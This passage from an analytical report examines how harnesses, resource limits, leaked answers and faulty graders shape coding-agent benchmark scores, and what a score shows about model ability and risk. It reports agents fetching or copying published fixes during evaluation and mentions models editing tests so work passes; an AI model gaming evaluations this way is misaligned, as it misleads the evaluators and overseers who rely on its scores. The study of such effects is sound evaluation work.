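Even a careful setup can have small faults. In the Pro V2 experiment, Pi and OpenCode made the agents use a different version of Node (the program that runs JavaScript) than the grader used. As a result, the grader crashed on 13 attempts and counted them as failures. Five of these were by Kimi K3 in Pi and two were by Kimi K3 in OpenCode. Kimi K3 resolved 11 fewer tasks in Pi than in OpenCode, which was the only significant difference between harnesses for either of the two stronger models. The fault could account for three of those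 11 tasks.

The computing resources available during a test can also change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that ran the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under different resource limits. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one, which stopped an attempt as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources.

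At first, loosening the resource limits mainly prevented crashes. With three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of attempts, but the score hardly changed, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits added almost 4 more points, because the agent could then install large packages or run tests that needed a lot of memory. On SWE-bench, five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the setups are known to match.

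### Leaked answers

An agent with network access can sometimes fetch the published fix for a task, and its score then partly measures its ability to look up answers. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models retrieved the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts (71%), and Claude models in 4 of 445. The DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that retrieved a fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for attempts that never used the network. The tasks in the two groups may have differed in difficulty, so the leak may not explain the whole gap. Liu and Han discarded all these scores and repeated the runs offline.

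Dan and colleagues found the same problem while preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2. A frontier model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With access to GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 tasks it no longer solved would be worth almost 16 percentage points on the original set of 731. The model may have remembered some of the other 237 solutions from training.

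The direction of the changes helps distinguish a leak from chance. Between reruns, changes from pass to fail and from fail to pass mostly cancel out. But when another team blocked leaks for SWE-Bench Pro Verified, its own repaired version of the benchmark, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes, according to Dan and colleagues.

Some task environments have leaked answers even without internet access, because they still contained later versions of the project's code. Zheng and colleagues removed the later code from 300 tasks and compared eight models' scores in OpenClaw before and after. No model scored higher afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Each figure comes from single runs, so the smallest drop could be chance. Claude models rarely looked up fixes in Liu and Han's runs, yet a Claude model lost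 the most here, so a low lookup rate in one setup doesn't show that a model won't use leaked answers in another.

A leak can easily be mistaken for a harness effect. If one harness includes a web reader and another doesn't, the first may score higher by finding leaked answers online, without being any better at repairing code. The Claw-SWE-Bench comparison of seven harnesses, the final runs by Liu and Han and the Pro V2 harness experiment all blocked outside access to the answers, so their results are more trustworthy than comparisons between leaderboard entries with unknown settings.

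### Cost differences that remain

Harnesses that resolve about the same number of tasks can differ greatly in cost. The table gives the average cost per attempt, which Liu and Han calculated from token counts and list prices. Where two numbers appear, they come from separate runs.

| Model and tasks | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard (yuan) | 0.56, 0.52 | 0.97, 1.06 | 1.81, 2.09 | 3.2, 4.0 |
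| HY4-Preview, hard (yuan) | 2.41, 1.63 | 4.13, 3.20 | 2.86, 2.42 | 1.7, 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard (yuan) | 0.66 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, larger set (yuan) | 0.147 | 0.148 | 0.143 | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard (dollars) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 1.08 |

The largest ratio was with GLM-5.3-Flash. Over two runs, Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, a small difference that could be due to chance. Each resolved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

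Token use depends on the instructions and tool descriptions that the harness sends with every step, how much history it keeps, and how many steps the model takes. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code sent about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with each step, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. Including the history, an average step in Claude Code had 75,000 input tokens, and an attempt took 88 steps, for a total of 6.6 million tokens. The total was 3.7 million in mini-SWE-agent and 1.9 million in OpenCode, where the model needed only 55 steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite its short instructions, because the model took 141 steps there, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

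Other comparisons also show close scores but uneven token use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap was clearly larger than chance would explain, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. On Pro V2, Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every harness.

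Spending more doesn't reliably raise the score, either. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, a full run with GLM 5.1 cost $525 in the nanobot harness and resolved 68.7% of the tasks, while one in Hermes Agent cost $389 and resolved 73.1%.

Token use affects the score once an evaluator limits tokens. In the first round with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. Liu and Han rescored those runs, counting every attempt that used more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. Claude Code's score fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7%. An agent that knew about the limit might have used fewer tokens, so the gaps could be smaller under a real limit.

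## What a score under one harness shows about a model's ability

GPT-4 Turbo resolved 8 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite (2.67%) in the retrieval baseline, where a search program picks the files and the model has one reply in which to write the patch. The same model resolved 54 tasks (18.00%) when Yang and colleagues ran it in SWE-agent, a difference far too large to be luck. The baseline score measures only what the model can do under the baseline's conditions. An evaluator who saw only that score in early 2024 would have been wrong to conclude that the model couldn't fix this kind of issue to any useful degree.

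The evaluator treated what the model did in one setup as the limit of what it could do in any setup.

### Ability and opportunity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) uses a tennis player to distinguish specific from general ability. A trained player standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball has the specific ability to serve, because nothing prevents her from serving now. If she is miles from a court and has no racquet, she loses the specific ability but keeps the general one, because she still knows how to serve and lacks only the opportunity.

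GPT-4 Turbo had no opportunity to investigate a bug step by step in the retrieval baseline, so any ability it had to do so did not affect its score. SWE-agent provided that opportunity without changing the model.

In a second sense, which Kittle's *On General and Non-General Abilities* distinguishes from the first, an ability is general if it works in a wide range of circumstances. A player who can serve only on a well-kept court with little wind still has that ability when she is away from the court, but it is fragile. Mistral-Medium-3.5 is a similar case. With eight tools, it scored about as high on SWE-bench Verified as the largest Nemotron model, but only Mistral's score fell sharply when both had just a shell.

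Psychologists draw a related distinction between competence (what a creature knows) and performance (what it does when tested). *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies it to machines and illustrates it with infants. Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they don't know things fall or just that they have poor control of their hands. So researchers showed them scenes in which an object either floated without support or rested on a surface. The infants stared longer at the floating object, which suggests that they did expect things to fall.

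Firestone also describes a chimpanzee that still failed after researchers had removed an obstacle. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Because signing didn't require him to speak, his failure is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language than the other chimpanzees' failure to speak. A language model's low score is similar evidence if it persists after an evaluator has fixed the obvious problems with the harness.

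Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define what it means for a model to have an ability. They treat a language model as the function that takes a list of tokens and scores each possible next token. Everything else, including the prompt and the rule for choosing a token from the scores, is a background condition. A model has an ability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at the task when it "tries". A model "tries" if its output is best explained as directed at the task, even if it has no will or intention.

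The word "reliably" rules out lucky successes. A program that picks tokens at random could write a correct patch by chance, but nobody would say it can repair software. Real agents are harder to classify, because they may resolve a task in some runs and not in others. GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent resolved far more tasks at least once in six runs than it did in any single run. Whether it "can" resolve a task that it fixes once in six tries depends on how much reliability is required, which the definition doesn't specify.

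### A score as a lower bound

Let S(m, h) be the resolve rate of model m under harness h, averaged over many runs, and let H be the class of harnesses that an evaluator is willing to count. The model's best achievable rate is

A(m) = the highest S(m, h) for any h in H

For any one harness h₀ in the class, it follows that

S(m, h₀) ≤ A(m)

A valid score is a lower bound on what the model can do with the best harness in the class. One harness that reaches 15% is enough to show that a model can resolve at least 15% of the tasks. To show that it can't, an evaluator must show that S(m, h) stays below 15% for every harness in H, including those that nobody has built yet. GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.67% with the retrieval baseline, 11.00% with the shell and 18.00% with SWE-agent. All three scores are consistent with a single value of A(m), provided it is at least about 18%.

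The bound fails if the score isn't valid, for example because the agent found a leaked answer. Chance can also push a measured score above the true rate, and this gets worse when an evaluator tries many harnesses and reports the best score. If ten harnesses were equally good and each ran once, the 1.5-point standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues found would make the highest score about 2.3 points too high on average. The evaluator can remove this bias by running the top-scoring harness again and reporting only the new score.

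### Which harnesses count

The definition of A(m) has a weakness if H can include any harness. A harness could store the human fix for every task and prompt the model to copy it into the repository. Almost any model would then score close to 100%, and an evaluator could never truthfully say that a model can't do something.

Harding and Sharadin answer this kind of objection by asking what best explains the output. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the right answer, but this isn't evidence that it can add. They propose a two-part test, in which the output should change when something relevant to the task changes, such as 24 replacing 23, but not when something irrelevant does, such as "plus" replacing the symbol. The model told to output 57 fails the first part because it still answers 57 when the sum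 is 58.

The same test works on the harness with stored fixes. If an evaluator rewrites the issue so that it needs a different repair but leaves the stored patch in place, the model submits the old patch. If the evaluator swaps in a patch for another task, the model submits that one. Its output depends only on the stored patch, so the score is evidence that the model can copy.

A harness that contains a second, stronger model is harder to rule out. The stronger model could write a new patch for any new issue, so the output would still change suitably if the evaluator rewrote the issue. To discover that the first model was only passing on the patch, the evaluator would have to change the patch while keeping the issue fixed. *SWE-Edit* describes a mixed case, in which GPT-5-mini read files and carried out edits for several other models. Those models still had to work out what to change, so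 their scores are evidence that they can diagnose a bug, but much weaker evidence that they can edit a file.

The choice of harness therefore depends on what the score is meant to show. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) state that an evaluator must list the decisions a benchmark is supposed to test, and that the harness must leave all of them to the model. If the harness makes any of these decisions, the evaluator can either return them to the model or describe the score as the performance of the whole system. The table applies this condition to the harnesses used on SWE-bench.

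| Harness | Decided by the harness | Decided by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval baseline | Which files to read | What to change |
| Agentless | The order of the steps, which of 40 patches to submit | Where the bug is, what to change, how to reproduce the bug |
| SWE-agent | Whether an edit with a syntax error stands, when the money runs out | Where to look, what to change, what to test, when to submit |
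| Stored fixes | What to change | Nothing that matters to the repair |

A high score in SWE-agent supports the claim that a model can investigate and repair a reported bug, while one in Agentless supports the claim that it can locate and repair a bug when a program plans the investigation. A low score with the retrieval baseline was poor evidence that a model could not repair bugs, because the model could not choose which files it saw.

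The class H needs other limits too. With unlimited attempts and a way to check each one against the hidden tests, even the random program would resolve every task, so H must limit the number of attempts and block access to the hidden tests. Harness designers also shouldn't tune on the tasks used for the final score, as happened with Meta-Harness. H covers only changes outside the model, so it excludes fine-tuning, which changes the weights and, on Harding and Sharadin's account, produces a different model. Someone assessing an open-weight release would also have to consider its fine-tuned versions, but as separate values of m.

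### When the harness does the work

Zhang and colleagues developed their condition after finding that one of their benchmarks violated it. In ComtradeBench, an agent downloads records from a simulated trade-data service and submits a clean set. The service sometimes returns errors, duplicates or summary rows that don't belong. In the original harness, fixed code retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed the unwanted rows and submitted the result. The model only filled in a few details, such as which query to run. Kimi and Claude each averaged 97.5 points out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

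The grader was also faulty because it checked the form of the submission and the agent's own account of its work, but never compared the records with the correct ones. A set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set.

The researchers then let the model make all the decisions that the fixed code had made, and graded the submitted records against the true ones. Eight models that had been indistinguishable under the original setup now scored from 0.974, for Claude Fable 5, to 0.000, for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B. To find out which change mattered, they ran seven of the models on one task with each combination of harness and grader. In the original harness, all seven submitted identical data, so they tied under both graders. In the new harness with the new grader, their scores ranged from 0 to 1.

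The zeros show that a harness can also leave too much of the work to the model. Llama collected about 83% of the records when the harness wrote the final file, but submitted an empty set when it had to write out every record itself. Its score of 0.000 under that harness doesn't show that it can't deal with an unreliable data service. The researchers dropped another task because it required the agent to write out 750 rows, more than would fit in a single submission.

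GPT-4o's results on the task with duplicate records show how much can depend on a small detail. It submitted a perfect set in 14 of 30 runs and a worthless one in the other 16. At some point in every successful run, it corrected an off-by-one request for page 0, which it never did in the failed runs. A clearer error message might have prevented many of the failures, though the researchers didn't test this.

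ComtradeBench is a small, artificial data-cleaning benchmark, so its results are weak evidence of how much of a SWE-bench score comes from the harness. Zhang and colleagues also tried the four harnesses supplied with τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Switching between them changed one model's average by up to 0.267, or 4 of 15 tasks. They note that noise of about that size is expected with so few tasks.

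### Weaker models in the same interface

The script that scored 96.8 was a control, and it showed that the harness could produce a high score without a capable model. An evaluator can run a similar check on any harness by putting a weaker model in it. If the weaker model scores just as high, the score is probably due to the harness.

Yang and colleagues tried Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder in SWE-agent and found their performance "subpar", though they give no figures. This suggests that SWE-agent's commands alone aren't enough to fix bugs. But Llama 3's context window held only 8,000 tokens, against GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000, and the instructions, the issue and the demonstration all had to fit in it. Yang and colleagues name small windows as a problem for many models. Llama 3 may have done poorly because it ran out of context, whatever its skill at fixing bugs.

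The experiment by Fan and colleagues is a better control because all their models had the same large context window. With the same eight tools, the largest Nemotron-3 model resolved more than two and a half times as many Verified tasks as the smallest. If the interface determined most of a model's score, the range wouldn't be so wide. The result still doesn't show how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the tools, since the tools could have helped every model a great deal without changing the differences between them. Even the smallest model got more than half its score from the special tools.

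### Does the ability belong to the model alone?

Some would say that GPT-4 Turbo and SWE-agent can fix bugs only in combination. This view treats bug fixing as what philosophers call a wide ability, which depends on an agent's surroundings as well as on what the agent is like internally. Narrow abilities depend only on what the agent is like internally. GPT-4 Turbo had the same weights in the retrieval baseline and in SWE-agent, so its narrow abilities were the same in both. With SWE-agent, it had a wide ability that it lacked in the retrieval baseline.

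At its core, a language model only produces scores for tokens, so without other software it can't write a single word, let alone a patch. A bare model therefore has no resolve rate. Harding and Sharadin accept that the boundary around the model is largely a matter of convention. They suggest treating whatever stays fixed across all evaluations as part of the model, and they would count a harness that chains many model calls in complex ways as creating a new model.

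Training a model in a particular harness makes it even harder to separate the model's ability from the harness's contribution. Much of what Nebius's coding model learned, for example, helped it only in certain harnesses. Dan and colleagues score the whole "system", so they don't have to attribute the ability to either part.

On the combined view, the 2.67% and the 18.00% don't conflict because they describe two different systems. But then the first score doesn't indicate how the model will perform when someone moves it to another harness. Harding and Sharadin discuss a filter that perfectly blocks every harmful answer. The product as a whole can't give such an answer, but the model inside it keeps the ability, as anyone who could run it without the filter would discover. The combined view is enough for a company choosing a coding assistant, which will use the product as sold, but not for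 a developer deciding whether to release a model, because other people will build their own harnesses.

### When one score is a fair estimate

If the question is only how well a given product does a given kind of work, the only harness that matters is the one the product uses, and the score under that harness estimates the answer directly. This works only if the benchmark tasks resemble the real work, and old public Python issues may not resemble it.

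When a model scores near the maximum under one harness, as Kimi K3 does on SWE-Bench Pro V2, another harness could improve the score only slightly. However, memorized fixes could have raised the score.

Agreement among different harnesses helps show whether a single score is a fair measure of a model's ability. In Liu and Han's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same in three harnesses, so any one of them fairly measured what it could do with ordinary tools. But someone who had run Qwen3.8-27B only in OpenCode would have underestimated it by up to nine points, and could not have known this from the score alone.

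You can often tell from the logs whether a low score is due to the harness or the model. With OpenClaw's minimal adapter, the many malformed patches were a clear sign that the low score reflected how the model had to submit its work. If most failed attempts instead end with a plausible but wrong repair, a new interface is less likely to help. Instructions also affect the score. Epoch AI tells models not to modify the tests. Without that warning, a model might rename a function, update the tests to match and produce sound code that fails the original tests.

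Evaluators can also check a setup by reproducing a known result. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, first reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 in Codex. A match makes a serious fault less likely, though both setups could still fall short of the best harness. When Epoch AI, an experienced evaluator, upgraded its harness, environments and token limits for Verified in February 2026, scores improved "significantly". Its chart now shows only results from the new version by default. Epoch made the three changes together, so we can't tell how much the harness contributed to the improvement.

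Epoch AI concludes, in a review of what SWE-bench Verified tests, that performance depends as much on the harness as on the model's capabilities. That is plausible for GPT-4 Turbo, whose score varied several-fold across harnesses. It looks too strong for current models in established harnesses, because Liu and Han found that switching the model changed twice as many results on hard tasks as switching the harness did.

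### Scores in risk assessment

The gap between one score and the best achievable score matters most when a developer uses a low score as evidence that a model is safe. In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests for the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In its August 2024 post introducing Verified, OpenAI noted that GPT-4's results on Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early retrieval setup to 28.3% with a harness called CodeR. Both figures come from a public leaderboard, so the harness may not explain the whole range. Still, CodeR's score showed that GPT-4 could do better than the 18.00% it scored with SWE-agent.

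A model can become more capable in practice without retraining when someone publishes a better harness. If a policy had required extra safeguards for any model that could resolve 20% of Lite, GPT-4 would have scored below the threshold with the retrieval baseline and, narrowly, with SWE-agent, but above it with CodeR. OpenAI concluded that risk assessments must consider what outside developers might add to a model, and that evaluators should repeat their tests as often as needed to catch a real change in capability.

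Faulty tasks also made the model seem less able than it was. GPT-4o in Agentless, the best open-source harness OpenAI tried, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which is consistent with the original set containing impossible tasks. OpenAI has since stopped using Verified to measure its strongest models, but a low score on a newer benchmark can also understate a model's ability if the harness is weak or the tasks are faulty.

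Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into prompts, tools and settings so that a model shows what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities so that evaluators don't underestimate them. The institute counts careful prompts and access to external tools among the ways to raise a model's performance after training. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (July 2026), a guide to automated evaluations, treats elicitation experiments as part of designing the test, before the evaluator writes the code and runs it. In the United States, formal guidance was still in draft early in 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for public comments by March 31 and described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning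 to emerge".

No amount of elicitation can prove that a model is unable to do something, because nobody can try every harness in H. As with Nim, evidence of inability gets stronger as evaluators try several quite different harnesses, repair the failures that look like interface problems and find that further changes no longer help. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result on the original SWE-Bench Pro is a modest example, since OpenCode's richer tools hardly raised its score and the next harness probably wouldn't have doubled it. A cautious policy would still leave a margin below its danger threshold for harnesses that don't exist yet.

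How often a model must succeed for the result to matter also depends on the risk. A coding assistant that succeeds once in twenty tries is of little use. But Harding and Sharadin note that with some harmful capabilities, evaluators may worry if the model succeeds in even one situation. For those capabilities, the average resolve rate is the wrong measure, and the share of tasks solved at least once in many attempts is a better one.

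### When a passing patch isn't good enough

The lower bound applies only to what the grader measures, which on SWE-bench is whether a patch passes the tests. A patch can pass them without being a fix the project would accept.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of this gap in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, from scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks, without knowing whether a patch came from a person or a model. Before the review, METR removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers not to penalize patches for lacking new tests.

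Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had once accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches they accepted on 34% of tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average than the automated test scores. The maintainers wouldn't have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

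Many rejections concerned code quality, such as a patch that was too long or ignored the project's conventions. In more serious cases, the maintainers found that the patch broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. When a patch didn't fix the problem, the benchmark had still counted the issue as resolved, so the resolve rate overstated even the narrow ability to fix the bug. The opposite error was rare. For 27 issues, the maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, and they found a valid patch for only one of those issues.

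METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt in one harness, while human contributors usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. Better prompts might have fixed many of the style problems, and newer models might do better without such prompts. The acceptance rate is therefore also a score under one harness. It is good evidence that those agents' patches needed more work than their test results suggested, but much weaker evidence about what the same models could have produced with a reviewer's comments.

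## Comparing models: one common harness or each model's own

Leaderboard operators can test every model in the same harness or test each model in its native harness, the one its developer built. The native harness is Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for Anthropic's.

### The case for each choice

In a common harness, all the models get the same tools, prompts and limits, so none of them can come out ahead because of a better file editor. Several independent evaluators work this way. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs every model on SWE-Bench Pro in Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line. SWE-bench's developers run the models themselves for their "bash-only" leaderboard on SWE-bench Verified. When the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it in February 2026, Claude 4.5 Opus led with 76.8%, one point ahead of Gemini 3 Flash.

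A common harness doesn't suit every model equally, since models tend to do best with tools like those they trained with. Running each model in its native harness avoids this problem and is closer to what customers use. But the scores then reflect the model and harness together, and a developer may have tuned its harness on the benchmark it reports.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, a December 2025 essay giving its authors' views and not the institute's, recommends choosing a harness to suit the evaluation's purpose. A standard harness is usually enough for comparing models, but finding out what frontier AI can do requires leading products such as Claude Code. The essay warns evaluators against customizing a harness for each model themselves, because they could easily end up tuning it to the benchmark.

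The choice of a common harness can change how models rank. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, an aggregator's copy of results from February 2026, gives scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight Qwen3-Coder-Next in three harnesses. Claude led 76.0% to 70.6% in SWE-agent and 74.6% to 71.3% in OpenHands, but trailed 68.4% to 71.1% in mini-SWE-agent. Across the three harnesses, Claude's score varied by 7.6 points and Qwen's by 0.7. This evidence is only suggestive, because chance could explain Qwen's small lead in mini-SWE-agent and an aggregator can make copying errors.

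Common-harness leaderboards also tend to lag behind new releases, since somebody other than the developer has to run the tests. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, a page from a company that sells tools for coding agents, gives two "best" scores for 2026. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 61.5% in the common setup run by Scale AI, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.9% in a list of developers' own results. The models differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the harness. Scale had no entry for Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.

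### What a native harness adds

CAIS tested three sizes of GPT-5.4 in both Terminus-2 and Codex on the original 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, all at the "xhigh" reasoning-effort setting.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex, run by CAIS | Reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

Switching from Terminus-2 to Codex added 4.2 points for the largest model, 12.4 for mini and 14.7 for nano. The largest model led nano by 13.1 points in Terminus-2 but by only 2.6 in Codex. Someone deciding whether the large model is worth its higher price could reach opposite conclusions from the two sets of scores.

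CAIS also saw a gap of about 25 points for the older GPT-5. Both patterns agree with the finding that stronger models depend less on the harness. The last column shows that scores can differ even when the named harness is the same, since CAIS's own Codex runs scored 0.3 to 3.7 points below OpenAI's figures.

A second test, *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026), found no gain. Its 53 tasks come from recent changes to SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on servers. They are much larger than a typical SWE-bench repair, and the median reference solution changes 553 lines in seven files. The researchers ran their two best models three times in mini-SWE-agent and three times in the native harness, all at maximum effort.

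| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Native harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.5% | 73.6% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.5% | 69.8% (Claude Code) |

Each score covers 159 attempts, so GPT-5.6 Sol passed 120 in mini-SWE-agent and 117 in Codex, and Opus 5 passed 120 and 111. The three-attempt difference means little. The nine-attempt difference is borderline, because the 95% interval for Opus 5's score in mini-SWE-agent is already ±4 points. The interval for GPT-5.6 Sol is ±6 points, so the test could easily have missed a gain as small as the 4.2 points CAIS found for GPT-5.4, though it would probably have detected one as large as nano's.

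The two studies don't really contradict each other. Williams and colleagues tested only the strongest models, for which CAIS also found the smallest gain, and they used a different common harness. Their result is still somewhat surprising for such large tasks, because Claude Code had clearly helped Qwen and DeepSeek models rebuild whole programs. They note that *DeepSWE*, another benchmark of long coding tasks, also showed no advantage for native harnesses.

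GPT-5.6 Sol generated fewer output tokens in mini-SWE-agent than in Codex, while Opus 5 generated more there than in Claude Code.

### A ranking that depends on the harness

The CAIS results also include Claude Opus 4.6, which can be compared with GPT-5.4 in two ways.

| Source of the scores | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS, both in Terminus-2 | 56.7% | 50.5% | Claude by 6.2 points |
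| Each developer's own report | 53.4% | 57.7% | GPT by 4.3 points |

Both leads look too large to be luck. In Liu and Han's experiments, changing the model flipped 26% of results on hard tasks. If these two models disagreed that often, the standard deviation of the gap between their scores on 731 tasks would be √(0.26/731), or about 1.9 percentage points. Both leads are more than twice that.

Between the rows, GPT-5.4 gains 7.2 points and Claude loses 3.3, a total swing of 10.5. CAIS could reproduce 4.2 points of GPT-5.4's gain by switching to Codex. The other 3.0 could come from different settings, different handling of leaked answers or an unusually good run. Claude's loss is harder to reconcile with the argument for native harnesses, because Anthropic ought to be able to get Claude to score at least as well as it does with a plain command line. CAIS doesn't state which harness Anthropic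 used.

If we take each model's best score from any source, GPT-5.4 leads by 57.7% to 56.7%, which is no real difference. If we take the best scores from CAIS's own runs, Claude leads by 56.7% to 54.7%, though CAIS didn't test Claude in Claude Code. The most defensible reading is that GPT-5.4 was more sensitive to the harness and that the two models were close when GPT-5.4 had tools it handled well. We can't conclude much about 2026 models in general from either ranking, particularly since OpenAI later judged about 30% of the task set broken.

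### Epoch AI's compromise and its February 2026 upgrade

Epoch AI has tried to make a common harness fairer by including more than one way to edit a file. Its harness for SWE-bench Verified has both an Anthropic-style text editor and an OpenAI-style patch tool, giving Claude and GPT models each a familiar tool. Other developers have often adopted the same tools. In February 2026, Epoch AI also began publishing separate results from Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's own harnesses.

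Scores from a common harness are directly comparable only if the harness stays the same between runs. Epoch AI's February 2026 upgrade improved its scores. It re-evaluated key models afterward, but its change log doesn't give figures from before and after. Comparing an Epoch AI score from January with one from March would therefore credit the newer model with part of the improvement that came from the upgrade. Three smaller updates followed by March 6, and Epoch AI didn't expect any of them to affect existing scores.

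Even in the same harness, evaluators can reach models in different ways. Most companies offer their models through an API, which lets other programs send them requests. *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI gains up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified by using its newer API instead of the standard one. MiniMax claims a 23-point difference on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. In one of the essay's tests, a service that forwards requests between companies failed to pass on the effort setting correctly, and an open-weight OpenAI model scored the same at low, medium and high effort.

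### Disclosing the harness instead of standardizing it

In the position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept two methods for comparing models. Evaluators can run all the models in one common harness, or they can use a grid of at least two models and two harnesses, run every model in every harness, and report how much the model and the harness each change the score. Zhang and colleagues want evaluators to disclose the harness with either method.

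They also make the stronger claim that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among models of similar ability. To test this, they ran three models in three harnesses of their own on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal harness had no retries and never shortened the history. The improved harness added retries, history shortening and clearer error messages. The full harness also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

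| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance across harnesses was on average 7.8 times the variance across models, but that ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses are compared. Zhang and colleagues picked these models because a public leaderboard rated them almost equal, and they designed the harnesses to differ. Those choices would produce a high ratio whether or not harnesses generally matter more than models. Their argument from Scale's leaderboard, where the six leading models lay within 4.9 points of one another, has the same problem, because the top few entries on any leaderboard tend to be close.

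The paper reports six rank reversals out of a possible nine. GPT-5.4, for example, led GLM-5.1 by 2.5 points (five of 200 attempts) in the minimal harness and trailed it by 2.0 points (four attempts) in the full one. Three of the six reversals involve a lead of half a point, or one attempt. The two runs of each model and harness combination never differed by more than one point, although the reruns by other researchers suggest that differences of two to four points would be normal on 100 tasks. The paper doesn't explain this close agreement.

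The harnesses may have been weak. GLM-5.1 reached 65.5% in the best of them, while Wizwand lists its predecessor GLM-4.7 at 70.4% in mini-SWE-agent on Verified. This comparison is rough because the grid has only 100 tasks, but the limits of 50 steps per task and 4,096 output tokens per reply may well have lowered the models' scores. The grid is good evidence that poor harness design can take around ten points off a model's score, but it doesn't show that choosing between two established harnesses matters more than choosing between two models.

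### Checking the published harness gains

The paper also has a table of eight harness effects from other sources, which needs careful reading. Four of the effects come from companies with a commercial interest in harnesses or agent tools. Morph supplied two of these, and LangChain (which makes software for building agents) and the web-hosting company Vercel supplied one each. The entry for Grok 4 relies on Anthropic and Vals AI, a company that runs its own evaluations.

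| Entry | Source | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-Bench Pro, +9.5 points | Morph | Its starting score of 45.9% is low, since CAIS got 51.4% with only a command line |
| Grok 4, Verified, +14 to 16 points | Vals AI and Anthropic | The Anthropic post is about Claude 3.5 Sonnet and predates Grok 4 |
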